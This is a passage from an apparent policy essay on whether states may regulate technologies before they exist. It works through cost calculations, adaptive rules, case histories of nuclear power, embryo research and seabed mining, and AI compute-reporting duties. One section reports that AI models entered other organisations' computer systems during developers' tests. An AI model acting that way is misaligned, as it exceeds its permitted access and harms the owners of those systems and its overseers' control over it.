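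The technology-policy writer Adam Thierer (2020) defends restraint on broader grounds in *Humanism, Ethics, and Responsible Innovation*. He argues that innovation has done more than anything else to free people from poverty, hunger and early death, so those who want to slow it must justify doing so. He also thinks that society can reject a bad product without a law. Google stopped selling its camera-equipped smart glasses to consumers within two years, after critics had called their wearers "Glassholes". One could add that officials who fear blame may be too cautious, because the victims of too little regulation are often easy to identify, while nobody can name the people whom a cancelled invention would have saved.

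Thierer would require critics to show that a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". The word "or" makes this test less strict than it sounds, because a harm that is improbable but catastrophic would qualify. In *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* (2022), Thierer accepts that "existential risks" need more immediate attention than other concerns.

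Ryan Hagemann, writing for the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, proposes a simpler test. Officials should first establish that actual harm exists, then check whether existing law already deals with it, and then whether a new rule's benefits would exceed its costs. The test's great merit is that it restrains officials from acting on harms they have only imagined. Anybody can describe how a new product might cause disaster, and a firm cannot disprove every such story. With evidence of an actual injury, both sides have something to examine, and the regulator knows what to prevent.

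Requiring actual harm before regulating works well when early injuries are small and later ones resemble them, but badly when the first injury is also the worst or when harm builds up for decades before anyone notices. Hagemann allows an exception where officials can clearly explain why they need a rule in advance, such as for fitting commercial drones into airspace that other aircraft use. With this exception his view is reasonable, but it no longer requires actual harm. It instead places the burden of proof on the regulator, as does Wansley, who makes that burden lighter.

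### What it costs to wait

Suppose an agency can impose a rule that costs 10 and would prevent a loss of 100 that has a probability of 0.2. Without the rule, the expected loss is 20, so the rule is worth having if the only alternative is never to act. But the agency can wait. Suppose waiting reveals for certain whether the danger is real, and no loss occurs in the meantime. If the danger is not real, the agency has saved 10. If it is real, the agency can still impose the rule for 10, unless the industry has become too powerful or the technology too widespread.

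Call the chance that the opportunity closes *q*. The expected cost of waiting is

0.2 × [(1 − *q*) × 10 + *q* × 100] = 2 + 18*q*.

Acting now costs 10 and waiting costs 2 + 18*q*, so acting now costs less only if *q* is greater than 8/18, or about 44 per cent. If the agency could be sure of acting later, waiting would cost only 2. Wansley thinks opportunities to regulate often close, while his critics think early rules often fail, so they can agree about the danger and still disagree about what to do.

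The critics' point also affects the result. If an early rule has only an even chance of working, acting now costs 10 plus half of the expected loss of 20, or 20 in all. Waiting costs at most 20, even if the opportunity is certain to close. The result also depends on the probability of harm. At 0.1, acting now never costs less than waiting, but at 0.5 it costs less once the chance of closure exceeds about 11 per cent.

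Waiting can do more harm than the calculation assumes. People may suffer losses before anyone discovers the problem, as customers did when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. Ahern (2025), in *The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation*, says the collapse showed many regulators that they could no longer leave the sector alone. She also notes that regulating late can strand investments, so firms may lose from a long delay too.

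### From a favourable sum to a right

A calculation that a rule would do more good than harm is a reason to want the rule, but it doesn't give anyone the right to impose it. A university laboratory that understood training runs better than the firms do could make the same calculation, but it would still have no authority to fine anyone. The calculation also leaves out less coercive options, such as paying firms to take precautions.

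Adding up costs also ignores who bears them. The result would be the same if the 10 fell on a farmer whose land the state took for a safety zone. Most people think the state would owe the farmer compensation. The firm has a weaker claim to compensation, because the rule limits a danger that the firm may be creating for others. But there is an 80 per cent chance that the danger does not exist, in which case the state will have imposed the cost on a harmless firm.

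A defender of the rule can answer that nobody has a right to expose other people to a one-in-five chance of serious loss without their agreement. The police may stop a drunk driver who has hit nobody and would probably have got home safely. This answer is good when the probability is well supported. The risk of drunk driving is estimated from records of many journeys, but a one-in-five estimate for a kind of run that nobody has attempted may be little more than an official's guess. Under Raz's knowability requirement, firms would also need to be able to see the grounds for the estimate.

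The reason the opportunity might close also matters. If lobbyists would block a rule that most people wanted, the state has a good reason to act before they can. But people might also come to value the technology and accept its dangers. Suppose the chance of closure is 50 per cent, enough to favour acting now, but 20 percentage points of that reflect the chance that voters will knowingly accept the risk. If the people who would suffer the loss are the ones who accepted the risk, the state should not count those cases as failures. That leaves a 30 per cent chance, at which waiting is the better choice.

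Wansley takes this objection seriously because people who live with a technology later may have a better claim to decide about it. He would let the state prevent new attitudes from forming only where they would predictably distort people's judgment. He cites a study in which people who knew almost nothing about nanotechnology did not divide along cultural lines over whether its benefits exceeded its risks. After they read two paragraphs about those benefits and risks, 86 per cent of those with a hierarchical and individualist outlook thought the benefits were greater, compared with 23 per cent of those with an egalitarian or communitarian one. This is weak support for a moratorium, because reading about the technology was enough to divide people, and a moratorium wouldn't stop them from doing that.

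### Rules that expire

Adaptive regulation is meant to let a state act early without committing it to its first guess. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends it as the default for emerging technologies, because officials know little at first and the technology keeps changing. Its main tools are expiry dates, scheduled reviews, and requirements that firms produce information. Hagemann proposes that every new rule expire within two years. Ahern adds regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out new products under supervision, and argues that officials should care more about learning than about getting a rule right the first time.

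The earlier figures show why these tools are attractive. Suppose that a temporary rule costs 3, prevents any loss while it lasts and preserves the opportunity to act later. If the danger proves real, the agency replaces the temporary rule with the permanent one, which costs 10. If not, the temporary rule lapses. The expected cost is 3 + 0.2 × 10, or 5, which is half the cost of a permanent rule now. The temporary rule also costs less than waiting if the chance of losing the opportunity to act is above about 17 per cent, compared with about 44 per cent for the permanent rule.

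The saving depends on the rule lapsing. If there is an even chance that officials will make it permanent after the danger has proved imaginary, the expected cost rises from 5 to 9, and most of the advantage disappears. Thierer cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that the US government had never updated 68 per cent of its regulations and had updated another 17 per cent only once. This suggests that a promise to review a rule is unreliable, though it doesn't show that the rules were bad. An expiry date is more reliable because the rule ends unless someone renews it.

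Wansley's argument implies that if a rule expires after two years and the industry has grown in the meantime, the firms may be strong enough to prevent its renewal just as the evidence for it arrives. His moratorium reduces this danger by limiting the industry's growth, but it places a heavier burden on the firms.

Catastrophic risks are also hard to manage by trial and revision, because officials would learn the most from an error too harmful to allow. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends that officials specify the extreme outcomes in advance and use scenarios to plan for them. This can help them notice a danger, but a vivid scenario is not evidence that the danger is likely.

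Adaptive tools nevertheless avoid much of the problem in premise 5. The premise is persuasive against a detailed permanent rule, such as one prescribing how firms must build models that do not exist yet. An agency needs much less knowledge to order a firm to test for a particular danger and disclose the result. It needs somewhat more than that to justify a short pause, and far more to justify a permanent ban.

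These tools do not remove the objection to coercion. A start-up with enough money for one year will not survive a two-year moratorium, even if the agency later concludes that the product was safe. Wansley says agencies should choose the least restrictive limits that protect the experiment and keep their options open. If only a full moratorium will do, the state has a good reason to compensate firms that turn out to be harmless. It should also announce at the start what evidence would end the rule, so that officials can't keep extending it for new reasons.

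### The evidence about AI in 2023 and 2026

Governments began to write rules for the largest AI models in 2023, when the case for such rules rested mainly on forecasts, experts' warnings and small demonstrations. People had already used AI for fraud and fake images, but nobody could point to a serious incident in which an advanced model had acted outside its developers' control. By late 2026, models were far more capable, and several leading companies had disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems during tests.

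The change matters differently under each test. The danger probably already met Wansley's plausibility standard in 2023, because nothing in computer science ruled it out. A follower of Gervais could have argued then that officials were merely ignorant, but that is much harder to argue now. Under Hagemann's test, entering somebody's computer system without permission is an actual harm, even if it does little damage. Officials would next have to ask whether existing law deals with it. Hacking laws are mainly about people who break in on purpose, so they fit a badly contained test less well.

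In the earlier calculation, suppose an official in 2023 put the probability of serious harm at 0.1. Waiting was then at least as good as acting, whatever the chance of closure. If the newer evidence raises the probability to 0.3, acting now is better once the chance of closure exceeds about 26 per cent. These probabilities are invented, and we cannot infer from the incidents how likely a catastrophe is. The incidents support rules about how firms contain their tests much more directly than they support a limit on the size of training runs.

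The incidents also cannot show that a penalty in 2023 was legitimate, because legitimacy depends on what officials had reason to believe at the time. They do suggest that the earlier lack of evidence was a poor reason for confidence. The public learned of these events because companies disclosed them, and, as Wansley describes, firms that hold such information have incentives to stay silent. This is an argument for requiring firms to report in order to gather evidence, even when the existing evidence is too weak to justify stopping them.

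In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) regard AI as a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on those capabilities. This position fits neither side of the older debate. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The three now criticise both technology executives who expect superintelligence to overcome these human and organisational limits and critics of the industry who rely mainly on slowing AI down. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object to preserving existing arrangements for their own sake. They consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

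If they are right about the pace of change, an agency has longer to learn before AI becomes too entrenched to control. The chance of losing that opportunity in any one year is therefore lower, and the case for waiting is stronger. This argument works best for harms that spread as people adopt AI, such as job losses. It is weaker for a model that enters another organisation's systems during a test, because that can happen before the developer has sold the model to anyone.

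Resilience has an advantage when evidence is scarce, because secure computers protect a hospital from human hackers whatever AI turns out to do. But building resilience can still involve coercion. If the state orders hospitals to improve their security, they have to pay to reduce a danger they did not create, and they have a better claim to compensation than the developers would.

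## Three practices regulated at or before their start

The reporting agency and its five firms are invented, so they can show only what follows from certain assumptions. Governments have faced real versions of the problem with nuclear power, human embryo research and deep-seabed mining. For each, we can ask what already existed when lawmakers acted, who authorised the rule, what force backed it, whether a supporting practice followed, and how lawmakers later revised it.

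### American nuclear power

When Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in July 1946, the US government had reactors that made material for bombs, but no country had a civilian nuclear industry. Congress created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and made it the sole owner of fissionable material and of almost every plant that could produce it. Companies could not build their own nuclear power stations. The penalties for disclosing secret data included death, if the offender meant to injure the United States and the jury recommended it.

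Congress acknowledged in the Act that nobody could yet determine how civilian atomic energy would affect society, and that "any legislation will necessarily be subject to revision from time to time". The Act also required the Commission to report to the President once a civilian use became practical, and barred it from licensing that use until Congress had had ninety days to consider the report.

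The managers' complaint about the first fine would have had little force against this monopoly. No company had a nuclear business to lose, and the rule was meant to control weapons, whose danger was already clear from Hiroshima. A state monopoly also doesn't depend on firms expecting one another to comply, as a reporting scheme does.

In 1954 Congress replaced the government's monopoly on nuclear power with licensing. An experimental government reactor in Idaho had generated a little electricity in 1951, but no private company had run a power reactor. Under the new Act, a company needed a permit to build a reactor and a licence to operate it, and wilfully running one without a licence carried up to five years in prison. Dresden, the first large plant that American companies financed themselves, began commercial operation in Illinois in 1960, about six years after Congress introduced the licensing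 requirement.

Premise 5 of the managers' argument, that a regulator cannot know what to require before the activity exists, was only partly true here. Government scientists had been running reactors since 1942 and understood the main hazards. They knew much less about how a large commercial plant would behave, so the two-stage licence let the Commission approve construction first and settle the remaining safety questions before the plant operated.

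But the people with this knowledge had built the technology and wanted it to succeed. The 1954 Act directed the Commission to encourage widespread participation in atomic energy and to protect public health and safety. From 1955, the Commission also subsidised demonstration reactors. Critics later argued that one agency could not both promote an industry and regulate it.

Their best early example was the Fermi reactor in Michigan. In 1956 the Commission's own safety advisers reported that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run at the proposed site without endangering the public. The Commission granted a construction permit anyway, and labour unions sued. In 1961 the Supreme Court upheld the permit by seven votes to two, because the Commission still had to make a full safety finding before the reactor could operate. Justice William Douglas argued in dissent that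 once a company has invested millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, but the accident did not seriously contaminate the area.

The Fermi case shows why the public had reason to doubt the Commission's judgment, though it doesn't prove that a separate regulator would have refused the permit. Congress responded in 1957 by making hearings compulsory and requiring the advisers' reports to be public. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Commission and gave its licensing work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. But after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the new regulator. More recently, critics have charged that the regulator is too restrictive. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress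 told it to rewrite its mission statement to say that regulation should not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy.

The penalties of 1954 produced compliance: utilities applied for licences from the start, since they could not legally operate without them. A supporting practice also requires people to treat the rule as a standard they hold one another to, and the clearest evidence of this comes only in 1979, when the accident at Three Mile Island led the utilities to found the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute sends teams that include staff from other plants to inspect each member. The title of Joseph Rees's book on the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the utilities' motive, which was that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

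### British embryo research

British scientists began fertilising human eggs in the laboratory before Parliament regulated the practice. Robert Edwards and his colleagues reported doing so in 1969, and Louise Brown, the first child conceived this way, was born in 1978. No statute covered the embryos that doctors created but did not transfer to a woman. In 1982 the government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend a policy.

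The committee's 1984 report proposed a statutory body to license fertility treatment and embryo research, and a criminal offence of keeping an embryo alive outside the body for more than fourteen days. The primitive streak, a line of cells that marks where the body will form, appears at about that age. Warnock wrote that people want "some barriers that are not to be crossed", and the committee preferred a number of days because everyone could tell whether a researcher had kept to it. In Raz's terms, the exact number is nested in a more general reason to limit what researchers do to embryos. Three of the sixteen members rejected embryo research altogether, so they saw no general reason to permit it up to any date.

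Parliament did not pass such a law for six years. Meanwhile, in 1985, the Medical Research Council, which funded much of the country's medical science, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority. It published guidelines, visited clinics and approved research projects, but it could not fine anyone or close a clinic. Most clinics and laboratories cooperated, but in 1987 the Authority fell out publicly with a London clinic that would not accept its limit on how many eggs or embryos a doctor could transfer at once.

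In Britain, therefore, people built a norm before the state enforced it, but they did so under threat. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 to give a second reading to a bill from the MP Enoch Powell that would have stopped embryo research. The bill later ran out of parliamentary time, but scientists had seen that the likely alternative to regulating themselves was a ban. The voluntary body began work a month after the vote. The resulting norm was real, but it does not show that professions will regulate themselves when no ban is threatened.

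The voluntary body's five years of inspections and published reports also gave Parliament evidence by 1990 of how a licensing system would work. On a free vote, in which the parties did not instruct their members, the Commons supported continued research by 364 votes to 193. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 created a statutory regulator, which took over licensing in 1991. Creating or keeping an embryo outside the body without a licence became a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. No licence could permit research beyond the fourteen-day limit, and the maximum sentence for breaking that limit was ten years.

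The regulator could easily have justified its first penalties to the managers. Clinics already sought approval, an elected legislature had debated the rules for years, and anyone who ignored them would have been breaking a standard that colleagues accepted. These reasons do not address the objection of people who believe that an embryo has the same right to life as a child. Researchers had agreed on how to treat embryos, but people who carry out an activity cannot settle by agreement whether it wrongs someone else.

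The fourteen-day limit is a weaker example of obedience than it looks, because for a generation nobody could have broken it. Embryo research was already under way when Parliament set the limit in 1990, but researchers could not yet keep embryos alive in a dish for anything like fourteen days. The first test came in 2016, when teams in Cambridge and New York grew embryos for twelve or thirteen days and then stopped. No federal statute imposed the limit on the New York team, which followed international scientific guidelines. This is good evidence of a supporting practice, because people kept to the rule once breaking it had become tempting, and some of them did so without any threat of prison.

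Parliament has revised the scheme repeatedly. The 1990 Act defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, and in November 2001 the High Court held that it therefore did not cover embryos made by cloning, which involves no fertilisation. Parliament banned reproductive cloning within three weeks, and higher courts later reversed the ruling. In 2001 ministers also widened the permitted purposes of research to include serious disease, and in 2008 Parliament rewrote the definitions. In 2024 the regulator itself proposed extending the limit to 28 days. Opponents will take this as confirmation that a barrier "not to be crossed" will be moved once research reaches it. Supporters can reply that the limit has lasted more than thirty years and that only Parliament can change it.

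### The deep seabed before 2025

Large areas of the Pacific floor are covered with polymetallic nodules, lumps of rock that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Companies tested equipment for collecting them in the 1970s, but nobody has mined them commercially beyond national waters. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), a record of the latest international talks, calls deep-sea mining "an activity never undertaken before". Still, states have been making rules for it for more than forty years.

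The US *Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act* (1980) forbade Americans to explore for nodules or mine them without a licence or permit. Companies that were already exploring could continue if they applied in time, but no permit could allow commercial mining to begin before 1988. Violators faced civil fines of up to $25,000 a day, criminal fines of up to $75,000 a day, and the loss of the ship and its cargo.

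Yet the main purpose of the law was to start an industry. Congress found that companies would not invest while the future legal position was uncertain, so it made each licence exclusive against other Americans. Much of a licence's value to its holder came from the threat of force against competitors. Congress also hoped that other states would pass matching laws and recognise one another's licences, and several did so in the early 1980s.

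Congress denied claiming sovereignty over any part of the seabed and relied on its authority over American citizens and ships. That authority easily supports a ban, since a state may forbid its citizens to do something in a place it does not own. It less clearly supports a permit, which allows a company to take and keep minerals and so affects everyone else with a claim to them. Congress answered that mining, like fishing, is a freedom of the high seas, so the company needed no one else's permission.

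Most other states came to reject that answer. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, makes the seabed beyond national waters the "common heritage" of humankind. No state may claim any of it, and states must share the benefits of mining fairly. The Convention came into force in 1994, after negotiators had changed its mining provisions to meet the objections of industrial countries. The Convention also created the International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, to control mining on behalf of its members. The Authority now has more than 170 members, but the United States has never joined.

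Congress expected such an agreement and described the 1980 Act as an interim measure that would apply until a treaty came into force for the United States. The Senate has never approved the Convention, so the interim law is still in force 46 years later. This is relevant to the case for adaptive regulation because Congress tied the end of its temporary rule to an event that might never happen, rather than a date.

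The Seabed Authority has had trouble writing rules for an activity nobody has carried out. It adopted exploration regulations between 2000 and 2012 and, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), has issued 31 exploration contracts. It has not authorised any mining. Its mining regulations are unfinished, and talks will continue into 2027 (Research Institute for Sustainability, *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?*, 2026).

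Part of the difficulty is that delegates want evidence about environmental harm before they agree on rules, but much of that evidence comes from companies that explore. The Authority's technical commission reported in July 2026 that many contractors were spending far less on exploration than they had planned, and that these contractors blamed the lack of mining rules. Earth Negotiations Bulletin describes a possible solution that delegates are discussing. A company would test its equipment on a small scale while exploring, then complete a pilot operation before starting commercial production. One delegate objected that two separate tests would cost too much. 46 countries favour a moratorium or pause until scientists know more.

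### The dispute over American permits

In March 2025 the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, announced that it would apply to mine under the 1980 Act instead of waiting for the Authority. The Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, responded that any unilateral mining would violate international law. In April President Trump ordered federal agencies to facilitate seabed mining, including in international waters.

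American officials can say that a treaty binds only the states that accept it, and that the United States has openly refused. Opponents of the permits can cite the American vote in 1970 for a United Nations resolution calling these minerals the common heritage of mankind. But Congress recorded in 1980 that the country had voted expecting a later treaty to define the phrase, so the vote is weak evidence that it accepted this particular treaty. The better argument against the permits applies whether or not the United States consented. If the seabed belongs to nobody, one country's refusal to sign a treaty cannot give its companies a larger share than others have, and the Convention is the only scheme for sharing it that most of the world has agreed to. That argument is strongest if the scheme can eventually be used to decide who may mine. If it never produces rules, states that want to mine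 can reasonably ask how long they have to wait.

The Authority has no police and no direct power over an American company, but it has some power over The Metals Company because two of the firm's other subsidiaries, one sponsored by Nauru and the other by Tonga, hold exploration contracts with it. The Authority's Council asked for an inquiry into whether contractors had broken their obligations, and the two subsidiaries took the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, an international court. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) notes that these are the first contentious cases the Chamber has heard. On 18 July 2026, the Chamber ordered provisional measures without deciding who was right. The Council then told its technical commission to give the contractors under inquiry the relevant information.

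A right of appeal should work roughly this way for a new regulator. The companies could challenge the inquiry before judges who do not work for the Authority, and the Authority responded to the order. This also suggests that the Authority's legal system has some effect even on a firm whose parent is trying to bypass it.

In other respects the system is weak. In July 2026 delegates were still debating who should be able to issue emergency orders to a mining company, and the draft regulations did not specify which part of the Authority would act if a company failed to prevent damage. Forty-nine members had been behind on their contributions for at least two years, and six of them had never paid. At the same session the Council extended the exploration contract of the Nauru-sponsored subsidiary. Greenpeace had warned that companies might take a lack of consequences as permission. Several governments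 replied, correctly, that the extension did not prejudge the inquiry, but the Authority had still imposed no visible sanction more than a year after the firm's announcement.

In the United States, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) decides on licences. When it first wrote its rules, NOAA dealt with exploration separately from mining, partly because of the industry's "evolutionary stage". The Metals Company now wants both an exploration licence and a permit to mine. At the July meeting the United States told other delegates that it had only announced the receipt of applications. By the end of September NOAA had certified the firm's exploration application, a step that comes before a licence. The Center for Biological Diversity and other conservation groups sued, alleging that NOAA had failed to release documents that the law requires it to make public (Center for Biological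 Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). A second company's application is also moving forward (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, 2026).

The company expects NOAA to decide on the licence and permit by mid-December 2026, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). So in early December the United States was close to a first decision on mining in international waters, and the Authority had neither finished its mining rules nor penalised the firm. The applications already overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres that the Authority has reserved for its own future mining operation and for developing countries. (The exploration leases that the US government awarded in November,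 which Tomassoni (2026), in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, reports, are a separate matter, because they cover the country's own federal waters.)

### Comparing the cases

| | US nuclear power | British embryo research | Deep-seabed mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| What existed at the time | Military reactors in 1946, experimental power reactors by 1954 | Research and fertility treatment, but no embryos kept near fourteen days | Exploration and tests of equipment |
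| Who authorised the rule | Congress | Medical bodies, then Parliament | Congress for Americans, a treaty for the Authority's members |
| What force backed it | State ownership, then licences and prison terms | Professional pressure and the risk of a ban, then licences and prison terms | Fines and forfeiture under US law, mainly control of contracts for the Authority |
| Whether a practice followed | Compliance at once, mutual inspection after 1979 | Yes, before the statute | Partly, with the United States outside |
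| Main revisions | 1954, 1974 | 2001, 2008 | 1994, with mining rules unfinished |

The nuclear case shows that a state can run a licensing system before the licensed industry exists. This does not refute the claim that doing so is wrong, because a rule can work and still lack legitimacy. But most of the conditions that the philosophical accounts require were in place on the first day, since Congress and the courts already had authority, the early rules took little away from anyone, and the danger was plain.

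The seabed case shows that the same task is much harder without a parent state. The Authority has a mandate from its members, but it depends on national governments to discipline companies, and the United States, the most powerful government involved, rejects its claim. It is therefore uncertain whether the Authority meets Adams's condition that a legal order must be effective, which was never in doubt for the British regulator. The United States can enforce its rules against its own companies, but other states deny that it has the right to grant what it is offering.

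Long obedience may be weak evidence of support for a rule when breaking it is impossible or unprofitable. Nobody broke Britain's fourteen-day limit on embryo research for 26 years, largely because nobody could. No company mined the international seabed for decades, and the depth of the water and the price of metals may explain that better than respect for the common heritage. What people do when they first have both the ability and a reason to break the rule is better evidence of whether a supporting practice exists. Embryo researchers stopped at that point, but one company has applied to go ahead with seabed mining.

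The critics' objection to the Atomic Energy Commission also applies beyond nuclear power. The Seabed Authority is supposed to regulate mining and also to mine through an arm called the Enterprise. At the July meeting, Ghana's delegates insisted that the Enterprise operate independently of the Authority's staff. NOAA has to protect the seabed while carrying out a presidential order to speed up mining. People who regulate an activity before it exists often want it to exist, because those who expect nothing from a technology seldom write rules for it. British embryo research had a similar problem while the medical profession licensed itself. Parliament dealt with it by barring members of the professions involved from chairing the statutory regulator or making up a majority of its members.

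The way these three cases were selected limits what can be concluded from comparing them. All are famous, well documented and still in progress, and they were chosen because they differ in who acted first: the state in one, a profession in another, and rival governments in the third. The selection omits any activity that an early rule stopped completely, since it would have left no industry, no regulator's archive and probably no history to consult. It also omits technologies that states wisely left alone and those they should have regulated early but did not. The three cases can show what is possible, but not how often early coercion succeeds.

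The three cases also cannot isolate what made the difference. British embryo research had a voluntary body before the statute, but it also had few laboratories, one dominant public funder and no military use. Any of these might explain why the norm took hold. For a fairer test, researchers would list technologies for which officials had proposed early rules, without knowing what happened next, and then compare those that states regulated with those they left alone.

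## Compute reporting by AI developers

Governments began to require reports from AI developers in 2023. Unlike the five invented firms, real developers already had some safety norms, but telling a government how much computing power they used was not one of them.

### What developers had already promised

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, voluntarily promised the White House that they would test models for dangers before release, share information about risks with governments and one another, protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work), and publish reports on their models' abilities and limits. Eight more companies joined that September. When the White House announced the first commitments, it also said it was preparing an executive order, so the companies, like British embryo researchers in 1985, made their promises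 knowing that compulsory rules might follow.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks. Each framework would describe which risks the company considered intolerable, how it would test for them and what it would do about them. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below the level it considered intolerable.

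They kept these promises unevenly. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was 53 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights. Some of those eleven may have had good security but chosen not to describe it. About a dozen companies had published safety frameworks by the end of 2025. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing detailed safety information. Google said it had kept the commitments.

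On Hart's account, a rule exists in a group when most members follow it and treat it as a standard. Publishing a safety framework came fairly close to meeting both conditions by the time California passed SB 53, a law on advanced AI models. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature found that the major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice", but that some developers' reporting was inconsistent or insufficient.

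Disclosure of training compute was becoming less common. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, withheld the model's size and training compute, citing competition and safety. Some developers, such as Meta, continued to publish their figures, but nobody treated reporting them to a government as standard practice. The bootstrapping problem is therefore more serious for a duty to report compute than for a law requiring safety frameworks, where it is mild because most large developers had already accepted the practice.

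### How to estimate a training run

A language model learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer multiplies and adds once for each of the model's parameters, another name for its weights. That makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Total training compute is therefore roughly

*C* ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

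The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and a little over a third of the 10²⁶ threshold that American lawmakers have used.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) also allow developers to estimate compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' maximum speed and the share of that speed achieved. The 3.6 × 10²⁵-operation run would take about 66 days on 16,000 chips, each capable of 989 trillion operations a second and running at 40 per cent of that speed. An agency that knew how many chips a firm had bought could use this method to check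 the firm's report without seeing the model.

The guidelines accept an estimate that is accurate to within 30 per cent. The true figure for the 3.6 × 10²⁵ run could therefore be between about 2.5 and 4.7 × 10²⁵, which is above the European threshold and below the American one. A run estimated at 1.2 × 10²⁵ could be on either side of the European threshold.

The simple formula works only for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. A model that has a trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion of them per token would need about 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 15 trillion tokens. Entering the full trillion in the formula would give 9 × 10²⁵.

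Officials must also decide which computation counts as training. The European Commission counts computation used to generate private training data, even data the developer later discards, but excludes safety tests and failed experiments. It also excludes the training of a larger "parent" model that a smaller one learns from, so a small model can fall below the threshold even if its abilities came from a very large one.

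### The American order and its revocation

*Executive Order 14110* (Biden, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could seriously endanger security or public health. Companies had to report their training plans, their security measures, who held the model weights and the results of safety tests. Until the Secretary set other conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Anyone with a sufficiently large computing cluster also had to report its location and capacity.

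The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Mercatus Center, a research centre critical of much regulation, described the Act as a Cold War-era law for ensuring the nation's defence. The Act lets the President demand information for studies of whether American industry can support national defence, and anyone who wilfully refuses can face a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. In a proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024), the Commerce Department argued that the armed forces would need reliable AI models, so the government had to know who was building them and how safe they were.

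The department had already sent companies a compulsory survey in January 2024. Its proposed rule would have required a company to notify it every quarter of any training run above 10²⁶ operations that the company was carrying out or planned within six months, and then to answer detailed questions within thirty days. After its last such run, the company would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report.

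The department estimated that between zero and fifteen companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters, and that the order's threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The rule for training runs therefore covered an activity that had barely begun, if it had begun at all. California's legislature considered a similar rule in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. A State Assembly committee described the bill's target as models so advanced that they were "not yet known to exist".

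President Trump rescinded the executive order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and the Commerce Department never completed the rule. The American reporting duty had lasted less than fifteen months. Nobody can tell whether firms would have kept reporting over the long term, because the government stopped requiring reports before they became routine. In 2026 Trump issued Executive Order 14409 on advanced models. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order's oversight as voluntary and short of formal licensing.

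### Europe's notification duty

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that its model will cross it. According to the guidelines, companies plan their computing before they begin training, so a provider should estimate the number of operations before the main run and may have to notify the Commission before training ends. The notification must give the number of operations to two significant figures and explain how the provider estimated it.

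The provider may argue that its model is not among the most advanced and so poses no systemic risk. It must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot avoid classification by arguing that its safeguards have made a powerful model safe. Before rejecting the provider's argument, the Commission must send it a draft decision and hear its reply.

Besides notification, a provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Compute triggers these duties too, and they demand much more of the provider than reporting a number.

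The notification duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines for another year. During that year it insisted that the duties already applied, although it had no power to enforce them. This resembles Hughes's distinction between a right to make law and a right to enforce it. The delay also gave providers time to comply before they could be fined. The Commission can now fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

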